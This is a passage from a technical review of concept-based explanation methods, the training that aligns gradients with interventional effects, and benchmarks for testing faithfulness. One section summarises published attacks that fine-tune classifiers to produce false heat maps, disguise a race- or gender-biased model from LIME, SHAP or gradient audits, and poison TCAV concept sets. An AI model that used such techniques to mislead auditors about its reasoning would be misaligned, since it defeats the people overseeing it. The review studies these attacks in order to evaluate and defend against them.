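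A second network, the proxy, learns to imitate a classifier that rates restaurant reviews from one to five stars. On ordinary reviews, the proxy learns to give the same output as the classifier. It also learns to imitate the classifier under intervention. Suppose a person rewrites a review that praises the food so that the food is bad and everything else stays the same. The classifier reads the rewritten review, while the proxy reads the original with an intervention that sets "food" to negative. Training pushes the proxy's output towards the classifier's.

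One version of the proxy receives the intervention as a special word added to the review. In the other version, the training code runs the proxy on any other review with bad food and copies a block of hidden activations reserved for food into the run on the original review. That block is the proxy's only information about the change in food, so the proxy has to learn to store information about food there.

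Wu and colleagues tested the proxies on CEBaB, a benchmark of restaurant reviews with human rewrites. They compared the predicted change in the scores for the five star ratings with the change in the classifier's output when it read the rewritten review. For a classifier based on BERT, a widely used language model, the average distance between the two was 0.74 with the best earlier method and 0.45 with either proxy. The error in direction fell from 0.59 to about 0.35, and the error in size fell from 0.44 to about 0.25.

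The improvement comes from training on interventions rather than from having more text. When Wu and colleagues gave the same rewritten reviews to a simpler imitation, which predicts the concepts and fits a logistic regression to them, its error was still 0.73. The quality of the pairs also matters. When they replaced the human rewrites with existing reviews that differed from the original in only one concept, the error of the input-based proxy rose to 0.63.

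The proxy is a separate network, so it can match the classifier's responses without reaching them in the same way. Matching is enough for many purposes, such as predicting how the classifier would respond if a review described bad food. A more direct method is to have a language model rewrite the review and then run the classifier itself on the result. With GPT-3 rewriting the reviews, this method had a lower error than the hidden-state proxy for one older type of network (0.49 against 0.54).

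Wu and colleagues also propose dropping the original classifier and using the proxy for both predictions and explanations. The hidden-state proxy explains its own behaviour with an error of 0.38, compared with 0.45 when it explains the BERT classifier, and predicts almost as well as the classifier (F1 of 0.69 against 0.70). This is a stronger result for faithfulness, because the explanation and the prediction come from the same weights. The test uses new reviews but the same kind of edit as the training, so it doesn't show how the proxy would perform under a different kind of intervention.

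One demonstration suggests that training on interventions can also improve gradients. Wu and colleagues computed a gradient-based score for each word in a review, counting only gradients that pass through one concept's block. After training on interventions, the scores highlighted "loud" for the noise block and "friendly" and "waiter" for the service block. This didn't happen in the ordinary classifier or in a network trained only to predict concepts from the blocks. But the scores for the service block also highlighted "delicious". The demonstration covers a single review, and although the highlighted words look sensible, it doesn't show that the scores match measured effects.

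### Rewarding large effects

Training can also target any large interventional effect. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, look for concepts in a frozen language model without concept labels. They learn ten directions in a hidden layer, summarise each input by how strongly it matches them, reconstruct the layer from this summary and run the rest of the model on the reconstruction. One loss keeps the prediction close to the original, and another keeps the reconstruction close to the original activations. A third, the causality loss, is the negative of the average change in output when a concept is removed, so minimising it favours concepts whose removal changes the output as much as possible.

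Their main test removes each concept and measures how much less accurately the reconstruction reproduces the model's predictions. For Llama-7B sorting news articles by topic, accuracy changed by 27.79 percentage points on average, against 2.83 for ConceptSHAP, an earlier method without the causality loss. This comparison overstates the new method's advantage. Before any concept was removed, ConceptSHAP's reconstruction reproduced only 17% of the model's predictions, compared with 82% for the new method, so removing a concept could not lower its accuracy much.

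A fairer comparison switches off only the causality loss. For a BERT classifier on the same task, the reconstruction reproduced 99.9% of predictions either way, and the average change rose from 2.95 points without the loss to 10.54 with it. The loss therefore has its intended effect, but the test measures nearly the same thing that the loss optimizes. If a model relies a little on each of many features, a faithful explanation should report many small effects, and a loss that rewards large effects discourages such an explanation.

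In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues removed the loss that keeps the reconstruction's predictions close to the model's. The average change rose further, to 17.41 points, but the share of the model's predictions that the reconstruction reproduced fell to 68%. The score for causal impact improved as the explanation became less accurate about the model, and they warn against trusting such results.

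They also ran a study in which people predicted the BERT classifier's topic for 100 articles, first unaided and then with an explanation. Accuracy rose from 72.5% to 80.5% with the high-impact concepts and fell to 68.5% with ConceptSHAP's explanations. Participants saw each article twice, so the second look may account for some of the gain, but it did not help those who saw ConceptSHAP's. Unlike the removal test, this result doesn't depend on the quantity that the loss maximises.

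### Training networks to accept corrections

When a doctor corrects a finding that a model predicted wrongly, the model's diagnosis should improve. Ordinary concept bottleneck models never receive such corrections during training, and the corrections sometimes make their predictions worse. In *Learning to Receive Help*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023) therefore simulate corrections during training.

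The network computes two vectors for every concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them in proportion to the predicted probability. A correction replaces that probability with the true value, 1 or 0. Each training step corrects a random quarter of the concepts on average, then up to six more chosen by a learned policy. The task loss includes mistakes made before and after these further corrections, but gives more weight to the later ones. With six corrections, the later mistakes count 1.1⁶, or about 1.8 times, as much. A separate loss trains the policy to pick the concept whose correction would most raise the probability of the right answer.

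The test corrects randomly chosen concepts on new images. Correcting about a quarter of the concepts improved accuracy by about 10% on birds and on photographs of celebrities, and made the network more accurate than all the models it was compared with. Without corrections, its accuracy on birds was 78.0%, compared with 79.0% for the same architecture with ordinary training. On celebrities, its accuracy without corrections was higher than that of the ordinarily trained network for some weights of the policy loss.

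Although this network responded better to corrections, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found more concept leakage in it than in ordinary bottleneck models or in the same architecture with ordinary training. This is probably because corrections preserve information that they would overwrite in a standard bottleneck. Setting "yellow belly" to 1 selects the network's "present" vector, which the network computed from the photograph and which may contain other information about the bird. A loss that rewards accuracy after corrections therefore also rewards putting more of this information in the vector.

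Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that such leakage may be a healthy by-product of richer concept representations. That is reasonable if the goal is accuracy, but it is a problem for explanation, because the measured effect of "yellow belly" then includes the effect of any other information its vectors carry. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also say that the network is more receptive to malicious corrections.

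*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* applies a similar idea to networks that have no concept units. It defines intervenability as the average amount by which the prediction loss falls when a user supplies concept values:

intervenability = E[loss before the intervention − loss after it]

Suppose a network gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.4, which rises to 0.8 after a doctor enters the true findings. The cross-entropy loss for this case falls by ln(0.8/0.4), or about 0.69.

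To intervene, the researchers train a probe that predicts the concepts from a hidden layer's activations. They then search for new activations, as close as possible to the old ones, from which the probe would predict the doctor's values, and run the rest of the network on them. Because each step is differentiable, they can fine-tune the network on the loss after the intervention. In the version they tested, fine-tuning changes only the layers above the edited one.

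They report their intervention results as curves rather than single numbers. On chest x-rays, supplying the true findings did not help the original networks. After fine-tuning it did, and the networks outperformed concept bottleneck models. Fine-tuning helped even without interventions, raising the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, from 0.789 to 0.808. It also improved the probability estimates. On synthetic data, the researchers needed only a small set of concept labels, and interventions remained effective when they cut that set to 0.5% of its original size. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they needed no human concept labels because a vision-language model supplied the labels. Fine-tuning did not improve performance without interventions on CIFAR-10, where the area under the ROC curve was 0.879 before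 and 0.873 after.

Intervenability does not measure faithfulness well. Correcting the concepts cannot improve a network that is already right on every input, so its intervenability cannot be above zero, however strongly it relies on its concepts. Before fine-tuning, the x-ray networks may have relied little on the findings, in which case an explanation that gave those findings small effects would have been correct. The researchers expect fine-tuning to strengthen the reliance on concepts. If it does, an explanation in terms of findings becomes more useful because the network has changed, but that explanation no longer describes the original network.

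### Contributions that add up by design

FaCT builds the network so that its concept contributions sum to the output, for new inputs as well as for the training data. It therefore needs no loss to penalise concepts whose effects don't add up.

A correct sum still doesn't fix what each concept contributed. The head that detects exactly one of two concepts, f = c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂, can be written as

f = (1 − c₂)c₁ + (1 − c₁)c₂

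With both concepts present, each term is 0 and the terms add up to the output, 0. The function can also be written as (1 − 2c₂)c₁ + c₂, whose terms are −1 and 1, which also add up to 0. But δ is −1 for both concepts, so neither way of dividing the output gives both effects correctly.

The mismatch arises because the weight on one concept depends on the other, so removing a concept also changes what the remaining one contributes. A designer who wants contributions that add up can fix the weights, as in a linear head, which makes the contributions match interventions but reduces accuracy wherever concepts interact. Letting the weights vary with the input can preserve accuracy, but the designer then has to remove the concepts and rerun the network to check whether the contributions describe their effects.

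## Experiments in which explanations were trained to mislead

A penalty on explanations can push them towards any target, including a false one. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, took three image classifiers that had already learned ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and fine-tuned them with the loss

L = L_task + λL_fool

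L_fool is low when the classifier's heat maps match a pattern the attacker has chosen. The attacker may want the maps to highlight the picture's frame, or to give low scores to the pixels that scored highest before. In the most ambitious version, the loss trains the classifier to swap the maps for two objects in the same picture, so that the map for "elephant" highlights a fire engine.

Heo and colleagues attacked two kinds of heat map. Grad-CAM weights the activations of a late layer by their gradients, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. They counted an attack as successful if the map for a test image was close enough to the target, by a threshold they set.

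| Network | Accuracy before | Hiding the top pixels (Grad-CAM): success | Accuracy after | Swapping the elephant's map (LRP): success | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 96.0% | 72.1% | 94.5% | 71.3% |
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 99.9% | 74.7% | 34.0% | 74.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4% | 98.3% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 71.9% |

Across all 24 combinations of network, heat map and target, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. The success rates for hiding pixels come from 10,000 images outside the training set, so the networks had not just memorised false maps for particular photographs.

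The new maps would be correct if fine-tuning had also changed which pixels the networks rely on. Heo and colleagues checked this in the DenseNet121 with hidden pixels by corrupting pixels in order of importance and recording how quickly the prediction got worse. When the original network's map set the order, predictions from the original and fine-tuned networks got worse at almost the same rate. Following the fine-tuned network's map did less damage than corrupting pixels in random order. The fine-tuned network still relied on the old pixels, and an intervention was enough to show that its new map was false.

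### Why outputs leave gradients free

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* why gradients are so easy to change. Photographs lie on a d-dimensional surface within the D-dimensional space of all possible pixel values, and d is far smaller than D. The task loss determines a classifier's outputs on that surface, and therefore its gradient along the surface, but not its gradient in directions that lead off it. They prove that for any classifier and any target explanation, another classifier exists with the same outputs on all the data and a gradient close to the target. After suitable scaling, the mean squared error between this gradient and the target is at most d/D, which is small for images because most directions lead off the surface.

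Networks were trained on three image collections to produce heat maps shaped like the number 42. The similarity between the maps and the target was about 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical, and the networks' accuracy changed by about 0.2%.

In their simplest example, a bank scores loan applicants with a linear model whose logit is 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. The bank then includes taxes, which are always 40% of income, as a third feature and adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the logit. This term is zero for every applicant, so no decision changes. But the weights, which are also the gradient, are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, so gender looks negligible.

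Interventions on this model give the following changes in the logit:

| Change to the applicant | Original model | Manipulated model |
|---|---|---|
| Gender from female to male | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Income up by 1, taxes fixed | 0.1 | 400.1 |
| Taxes up by 1, income fixed | 0 | −1,000 |
| Income up by 1, taxes up by 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both models are linear, so each gradient correctly gives the effect of changing one feature alone, and an alignment loss would be zero before and after the manipulation. The explanation is misleading because income never rises without taxes rising too. An auditor who changes only gender would still find its full effect of 1.8, but one who ranks features by effect would put gender last.

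As a defence, Anders and colleagues remove the part of the gradient that points away from the surface on which the data lie. For both versions of the bank's model, this leaves about 0.90 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for taxes. The defence is harder to apply to images because the surface is unknown and must be estimated, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10.

Attackers can also change the image instead of the network. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) took 100 ImageNet pictures for each of six heat-map methods and adjusted the pixels until each picture's heat map matched that of an unrelated picture. The adjustments were barely visible, the predicted class always stayed the same, and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001.

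Dombrowski and colleagues attribute this to curvature. The gradient is perpendicular to the surface of inputs that share the same output, so it can turn sharply over a short distance only if that surface bends sharply. They prove that the change in the gradient's direction is at most the largest curvature times the distance travelled along the surface. The proof requires a smooth network, but ReLU networks have kinks where the gradient jumps. They recovered the original heat maps by replacing ReLU with a smooth approximation only when computing the explanation.

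An alignment loss does not rule out such changes in the gradient, because it does not constrain interactions between concepts. In the earlier head f = c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂, changing c₂ from 0 to 1 changes the gradient for c₁ from 1 to −1. The interventional effect changes in the same way, so the new explanation is still correct for the altered input. Alignment therefore protects users from misleading explanations only if gradients and effects also agree on altered inputs, which training on ordinary photographs does not ensure.

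### Classifiers that detect altered inputs

LIME and SHAP query a model on altered inputs, so they don't depend on gradients, but those inputs often look unlike real data. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited this with a classifier that uses a detector to send real inputs to a biased model and altered ones to a harmless model.

On COMPAS, the reoffending data, the biased model used only race and the harmless one used only a made-up feature unrelated to race. LIME ranked the made-up feature first for every held-out defendant, and SHAP did so for 84% of them. The combined classifier still matched the biased model's predictions for all held-out defendants in the version built against LIME, and for 91% in the version built against SHAP. The attack on LIME worked once the detector's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was above about 0.8.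 The attack on SHAP began to work at about 0.45, but hiding race completely required a very accurate detector.

The explanations were roughly right about how the classifier treated altered inputs but wrong about how it treated real people. Concept interventions have a similar weakness. Suppose a bottleneck usually gives absent concepts values between 0.02 and 0.2. Setting a concept to exactly 0 then creates an input that the head can distinguish from real ones, and the head may respond to it differently than to a photograph without the concept. Sampling the "absent" value from the bottleneck's outputs for real photographs without the concept would make altered inputs harder to distinguish from real ones.

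### Attacks on concept explanations

TCAV depends on a set of example pictures as well as on the network, and an attacker can change either. Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, changed only the pictures that define a concept, leaving the classifier and its predictions the same. They slightly altered each picture of stripes to move its activations towards those of unrelated pictures. The importance of stripes for zebras, measured with a version of the TCAV score that includes the size of the derivative, fell from 0.69 to 0.29 at one layer and from 0.90 to 0.39 at the next. They also made corgis look important for recognising honeycombs by moving pictures of corgis towards honeycomb textures.

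The altered pictures also misled TCAV on two types of network that Brown and Kvinge had not used to create them. Adding random noise to the pictures of stripes lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.62 at the second layer but made little difference at the other three layers they tested. A TCAV score can therefore be unreliable even if nobody has tampered with it.

The choice of non-concept pictures also affects the concept vector. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show in *Concept activation vectors* that, for one common method, the expected vector is the average activation for the concept minus the average for the non-concept pictures. Any shift in the second average therefore moves the vector by the same amount in the opposite direction. They demonstrate the worst case by choosing a vector that pushes the derivatives for selected classes towards a chosen sign. The analyst then measures along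 a different direction, and an alignment loss that trains the network along one direction gives no guarantee for another.

Other attacks change the input so that the network detects the wrong concepts. *Factor Graph-based Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) describes an erasure attack on bottleneck models. The attack lowers a concept's value below the threshold for "present" without changing the predicted class. A masked alignment loss doesn't help against this attack, because the mask removes the erased concept from both J and δ. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that altered prompts change the concepts that sparse autoencoders detect in several open language models.

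Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, attacks a concept bottleneck model for bird classification by altering pixels until the changed concepts cause a wrong classification. The paper also proposes a training penalty that makes the concepts more stable. Sridhar reports that the penalty raises the smallest successful change from 0.46 to over 4,200 and keeps accuracy within 2.2% of the original. The 4,200 figure is hard to interpret because, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, two colour photographs of 299 × 299 pixels can differ by at most about 518 in Euclidean distance. Unless Sridhar used another scale or measure of distance, the attack probably failed to find a valid image, and a different attack might still succeed.

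### What an alignment loss rules out

Unlike these attacks, the alignment loss takes its target from the model's own response to interventions. If its squared error is low, a concept cannot have a large gradient when removing it has no effect. Heo and colleagues chose the heat maps they wanted, and those false maps would have conflicted with a loss that compared them with the measured effects of removing pixels.

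This protection covers only the interventions in the loss, as the bank's model shows, and the same problem can arise with concepts. Suppose an aircraft must either climb or dive, so exactly one of the two concepts is active. Adding K × (climb + dive − 1) to one class's logit, for any number K, changes no prediction on correctly labelled data. But it increases both the gradient and the removal effect of the active concept by K, because the intervention removes "climb" without adding "dive". The extra K remains when effects are measured on margins, since the term affects only one class. Switching from "climb" to "dive" in a single intervention eliminates it, because the two contributions of K cancel.

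The loss also covers only named concepts. If a lending model has no gender concept but gender reaches the head through a side channel, the named concepts may have tiny gradients and effects that agree perfectly. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) finds some evidence of such bypassing in existing concept models. Models respond more strongly to both correct and incorrect concept values when they score higher on the paper's measure of how well the bottleneck works. The paper cautions that this does not directly measure leakage.

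### Whether honest training would find these solutions

None of these experiments shows that an honest developer would end up with a misleading explanation. The attackers chose what the explanation should show and trained the network to produce it, and even then they sometimes failed. Swapping heat maps did not work in DenseNet121. Heo and colleagues also targeted SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many noisy copies of an image, but getting a convincing false map lowered top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among the network's five best guesses) by about 10 points.

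Ordinary training can still produce inaccurate gradients. Anders and colleagues describe the slopes that lead off the data as "essentially chosen at random", because the task loss does not determine them. Without an attacker, the errors are therefore more likely to look like noise than to consistently hide the importance of gender. A concept head has far fewer inputs than an image classifier, but this doesn't necessarily make its gradients more reliable. If its training inputs are all yes-or-no labels, they are isolated points, and the task loss doesn't determine any of the slopes.

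The attacks show that a low explanation loss on new images is weak evidence of faithfulness, since the false maps of Heo and colleagues also matched their targets on new images. A low alignment loss is better evidence because its target is a measured effect, but the loss may favour some misleading solutions, depending on how it compares J with δ. As with a term shared by all the logits, squared error does not reward climb-or-dive terms, but a cosine can when there are two or more such pairs of concepts.

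The task loss penalizes these terms only if the predicted values for a pair do not add up to 1. For example, 0.95 for "climb" and 0.10 for "dive" add up to 1.05, so a term with K = 10 moves the logit by 0.5, which may make the prediction worse. If the network computes the two values with a softmax, they always add up to 1, so the task loss does not penalize the terms.

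## Tests that do not reuse the training loss

A match between a network's gradients and its interventional effects on held-out photographs doesn't show that alignment training has made the explanations more faithful. The test uses the same choices as the loss: the method of removing a concept, the value that stands for "absent", the mask and the output scale. If one of these choices rewards a misleading solution, the test score rises along with the training score.

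An independent test must measure the effect in a way that the training loss did not. Rountree and colleagues partly did this, with an estimator that avoids the zero state used in their losses. Other researchers change the input itself, or check whether an explanation contains enough information to reconstruct the output.

### Reviews that people rewrote

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built *CEBaB* by asking crowdworkers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) in each edit and leaving the rest alone. If a review praises the lobster, one edit might call the lobster terrible and another might remove any mention of it. The originals and edits total 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled each text, and for 99% of the edits the majority label matched the intended change.

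As in the tests of Causal Proxy Models, an explanation's error is the distance between the change it predicts in the classifier's class scores and the actual change when the review is edited. Abraham and colleagues use cosine distance, which compares only direction, norm difference, which compares only length, and Euclidean distance, which depends on both. The norm difference would be especially informative after training with a cosine loss, because that loss ignores length.

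A simple baseline was the best method overall. To predict how the classifier's output would change if the food in a review were bad, it finds another real review with bad food and the same labels for the other aspects, then takes the difference between the classifier's outputs on the two reviews. Most of the published methods did worse, including TCAV. But TCAV's result is weak evidence against gradients, because the adapted version was not given the direction of the change, so it gives the same answer whether an edit turns good food into bad food or removes any mention of the food. A fair test of J would multiply it by the change in the concept.

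The benchmark also distinguishes a concept's effect on the model's predictions from its effect on people's ratings. Changing the food from negative to positive raised people's ratings by 1.84 stars on average and the predictions of a BERT classifier by 1.90. For service, the increases were 0.98 and 1.42. A faithful explanation of the classifier should therefore report an effect of about 1.42 for service, although that overstates how much service matters to diners.

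Abraham and colleagues keep each review and its edits in the same split of the data. They also provide a training set with only one text from each group, so that a classifier cannot learn the effects by comparing versions. Causal Proxy Models are trained on pairs of original and edited reviews, so their scores on this benchmark are not independent of their training. The edits remain a weakness. Many changed about a quarter of the text, but another large group changed about three quarters, and rewriting that much could easily change more than what the review says about the food.

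### Texts from a known causal model

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid human edits by generating the texts from causal models that they wrote themselves. They built three datasets: interviews with nurses about workplace violence, forum posts describing symptoms, and personal statements from job applicants. They make each pair as follows:

1. They draw values for at least eight concepts from the causal model, which specifies how each concept depends on others and on random noise.
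2. GPT-4o writes a text from these values, an invented persona and a template based on real documents. It runs at temperature zero, so that the same instructions should always give the same text.
3. They change one concept, keep the noise, persona and template, and recompute every concept that depends on the changed one. GPT-4o then writes the new text.

Because of step 3, the reference effect includes indirect effects, which δ_j leaves out. In the job data, for example, gender affects an applicant's rating only through concepts such as education and work experience. A fair test of δ has to change every concept that differs between the two texts and compare the joint effects.

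Toker and colleagues also introduce a measure called order-faithfulness, which tests whether an explanation ranks two changes correctly. Suppose a classifier has three classes. Changing an applicant's education shifts their probabilities by (−0.30, 0.10, 0.20), and changing race shifts them by (−0.05, 0.03, 0.02). Subtracting the second from the first gives (−0.25, 0.07, 0.18). If an explanation predicts (−0.10, 0.08, 0.02) for education and (−0.02, −0.01, 0.03) for race, the same subtraction gives (−0.08, 0.09, −0.01). The signs agree for two of the three classes, so the score is 0.67. Multiplying all the predicted effects by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged. This suits methods whose scores have no natural scale, but an explanation whose effects are all too small by the same factor isn't penalized.

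The best method tested had an average error of 0.34, where 0 is perfect, and an order-faithfulness of 0.74. Like the CEBaB baseline, it retrieves a similar real example, but it measures similarity with a network fine-tuned on the same task. Asking a language model to write the counterfactual gave an error of 0.55 and an order-faithfulness of 0.49, about what guessing the signs would give.

On CEBaB, earlier researchers found the opposite ranking. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating the way people edit short reviews, which helps only when human edits are the reference. This is plausible, but the matching methods also have an advantage on the other benchmark, because their candidates come from the same generator as the test texts. Good results on either benchmark could partly reflect how its counterfactuals were produced, so an aligned network should be tested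 on both.

These results include little evidence on gradients. Toker and colleagues combined TCAV with ConceptSHAP and used the combination only to rank concepts over a whole dataset. They list its top three concepts in two cases. Only one of the three was correct in each case, whereas the best matching method got two right in one case and all three in the other. No one appears to have published a test of an alignment-trained network on either benchmark.

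### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

A tester can check whether an explanation accounts for the network's output without changing anything. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, do this for methods that discover their own concepts in the last layer of an image classifier. They multiply each concept's activation by its stated importance, add up the products for each class and compare the result with the network's output. One of their error measures is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, which is the share of probability that the explanation assigns to different classes than the network does.

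They checked the test itself on explanations whose quality they already knew. The perfect explanation used the last layer's own weights. They then randomised the importances, and finally the concepts too. The table compares their measure with two older tests that also rebuild the output. For the older tests, it gives the share of images on which the rebuilt output had the same top class as the network's output.

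| Explanation | ICE test: same top class | ConceptSHAP test: same top class | Kumar and Ahuja: probability error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 9.0% | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 100% | 9.0% | 0.862 |
| Random importances and concepts | 3.3% | 97.6% | 0.883 |

The two older tests do not use the importances, so randomising the importances did not change their results. The ConceptSHAP test also trains a small network to do the rebuilding, and in the version shown this network recovered the right class from meaningless concepts. A test that learns its own way of interpreting an explanation can credit the explanation with information that no user could get from it.

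Kumar and Ahuja then evaluated seven existing methods on photographs of everyday objects, with five concepts per class. The best had a probability error of 0.195. Another method reproduced the network's top class on 99.7% of images but had an error of 0.384, so agreement on the top class is weak evidence that the rest of the output matches.

Their measure covers only a final linear layer, where the alignment loss has nothing to correct. We can extend it to a nonlinear head by starting from the output with all concepts absent and adding J_j c_j for each concept. In the saturated sigmoid example, the output starts at 0.047 and should reach 0.99988. The rebuilt output reaches only 0.049 with the original gradients, and 0.142 with the alternative head, whose gradients equal its removal effects exactly. Either concept is nearly sufficient without the other, so even perfectly aligned scores account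 for only a tenth of the rise and would badly mislead a user who took them as a full account of the prediction.

Rebuilding the output is also an incomplete test, because an explanation can reproduce the outputs for unaltered inputs and still predict the wrong response to a change. It complements interventions but doesn't replace them. Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests altogether because of the problems with choosing an "absent" value. Those problems also affect δ.

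### Changing the input instead of the network

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2026) raises another objection to interventions inside a model, which is that the intervention and the explanation share parameters. It therefore alters the model's input instead. The alignment loss is an extreme case of this problem, since training adjusts the shared parameters until the intervention and the explanation agree.

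One test uses detectors that score how unusual each moment of a surveillance video is. The detectors take features from a separate encoder as input, not pixels. A second network turns these features into a graph of agents, actions and outcomes, such as police officers, an arrest and a restrained suspect. A generator then reconstructs the features twice, once from the full graph and once with part of it missing. The difference in a detector's accuracy between the two versions measures how much it depends on the missing content. Every detector receives the same reconstructions, so the results are comparable across detectors.

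The full set of checks covered six detectors, with one dataset and one encoder. Reconstructing from the full graph changed the area under the ROC curve (AUC) by at most 0.3 points. Removing every node that led to an outcome lowered AUC by 4.2 to 6.8 points, while removing the same number of random nodes lowered it by at most 1.1 points. The random removals typically moved the features further, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the difference.

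D'Amicantonio and Bondarev trained this generator only to reconstruct features. When they also trained one to push the altered versions away from the original, the outcome removal lowered performance clearly more than the random one for only one of the six detectors. For another detector, random removals lowered performance by 42.5 points and the outcome removal did not lower it at all. Training an intervention to produce a contrast made the contrast useless as evidence, and an alignment loss that can change δ carries a similar risk.

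D'Amicantonio and Bondarev's own method isn't completely independent of the training loss either. They trained the graph network to respond strongly when outcomes are removed, and without that objective, removing outcomes had no more effect than random removal. The graphs also depend on the vision-language model that supplied the training examples. Different models connected the nodes in largely different ways, even for the same video. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev therefore describe their result as dependence on content that the graph encodes, not as the effect of removing a concept.

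One of their results bears directly on the alignment loss. Removing a single node on the path to an outcome, along with anything that depended on it, changed accuracy by at most 0.28 points, while removing the whole set changed it by at least 4.2. Removing nodes only one at a time would have made them all seem unimportant.

### When an intervention leaves the natural range

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) studied how far interventions push a network's activations from those that real inputs produce. They found clear shifts with several common techniques, including adding the average difference between two groups of activations and replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction.

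Some shifts do no harm. If later layers don't use a direction, moving an activation along it can't affect the output. Sometimes later layers use only the sign of a value, so an intervention may combine two values that never occur together and still show correctly how the network responds to the sign.

Other shifts activate parts of the network that real inputs leave silent. Grant and colleagues construct an example with four input values and three ReLU units, where a positive total from the three units means class A. The real inputs are:

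- class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
- class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

The third unit computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), which is zero for all four inputs. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class-B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the third unit outputs 0.5 and the other two output zero. The prediction changes to class A, as a researcher would hope, but only because of a unit that is not used to classify real examples of class A.

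An alignment loss could make this problem worse. If removing a concept activates such a unit, δ includes the unit's contribution, and training pushes J to include it too. The two values would then match, but both would include a response that no real input triggers.

Tests may also miss the damage. Grant and colleagues extend their example by adding a context value that can switch the prediction to a third class. After the intervention, a value just above 0.75 is enough to switch it, although no real input would switch until the value was above 1. A test with only low context values would not detect this difference.

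They recommend reporting any units that become active only under intervention, moving altered activations back towards real ones, and repeating the test in different contexts. The second remedy can fail because a mixture of real activations can also be unnatural. In their example, moving the altered input to the nearest mixture of the two class-A inputs gives the midpoint between them, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units output zero for this midpoint, so the network doesn't classify it as class A.

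Training can reduce the shift. In a synthetic task, Grant and colleagues added a loss that pulls altered activations towards the average of real ones with the intended values. The measured shift fell from 0.043 to 0.024, while the interventions still produced the intended output 97.7% of the time, down from 98.1%. They tested this only in simple settings and have no reliable way to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones.

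### When the effect belongs to something else

Even a perfectly measured δ can belong to something other than the named concept. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) study this problem in models that add a concept layer to an existing network. They show that these models can reach competitive accuracy even when the layer's units are random and have no meaning. If the network's activations vary in only m independent directions, m or more random combinations of the activations generally preserve all the information. A suitable head can then reconstruct the original activations and classify them as before.

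Gradient-based and interventional effects can match even when the concept labels are arbitrary. Suppose a network has two activations, a₁ and a₂, and its logit is a₁. A concept layer stores c₁ = a₁ + a₂, which the designer calls "yellow belly", and c₂ = a₁ − a₂, which the designer calls "red beak". The head recovers the logit as (c₁ + c₂)/2. Both gradients are 0.5, and changing either unit from 1 to 0 lowers the logit by 0.5. J and δ agree exactly and the network loses no accuracy, but the explanation gives no true information about bellies or beaks.

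This is the most extreme form of concept leakage. In milder cases, δ measures the combined effect of the concept and the leaked information. Comparing J with δ cannot separate the two, because both represent the unit as a single number.

Schmalwasser and colleagues identify two other reasons a unit may not match its name, even without leakage. The designer may have learned the concept from pictures that look unlike those in the task, which can be checked by training a classifier to tell the two collections apart. Or the concept labels may come from a vision-language model that makes consistent mistakes, such as always reporting "sky" and "clouds" together. These mistakes become part of what the unit represents, whereas random ones tend to cancel out during training.

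Checking whether a network uses the same internal concepts in related situations might be a way to avoid interventions. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* tests this for chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out its steps before answering. For each question, the researchers measured the similarity between the concepts active when the model answered directly and those active when it answered after reasoning. They then removed the shared concepts and recorded how much the answer's probability fell.

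High similarity barely predicted a large drop. Among cases with above-median similarity, 54% also had an above-median effect, compared with the 50% expected by chance (a lift of 1.08, or a correlation φ of about 0.08 for an even split). The shared concepts still mattered as a group, since removing the same number of other active concepts had almost no effect, even when the disturbance was the same size. These results show that similar representations are poor evidence of similar effects, but they concern two ways of answering a question in a language model, so they don't predict how an aligned concept bottleneck would perform.

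### A protocol

A convincing test needs a control, which is the same network trained on the same data but without the alignment loss (λ = 0). The tester trains both versions from several random starting points and measures effects on the margin between two classes. In each test below, the predicted effect is J times the change in each concept, summed over the concepts that change, and the true effect comes from running the network. The tester should divide errors by the spread of the true effects, because otherwise a network that responds less to everything would look more accurate.

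| Test | If aligned gradients predict clearly better than the control's | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
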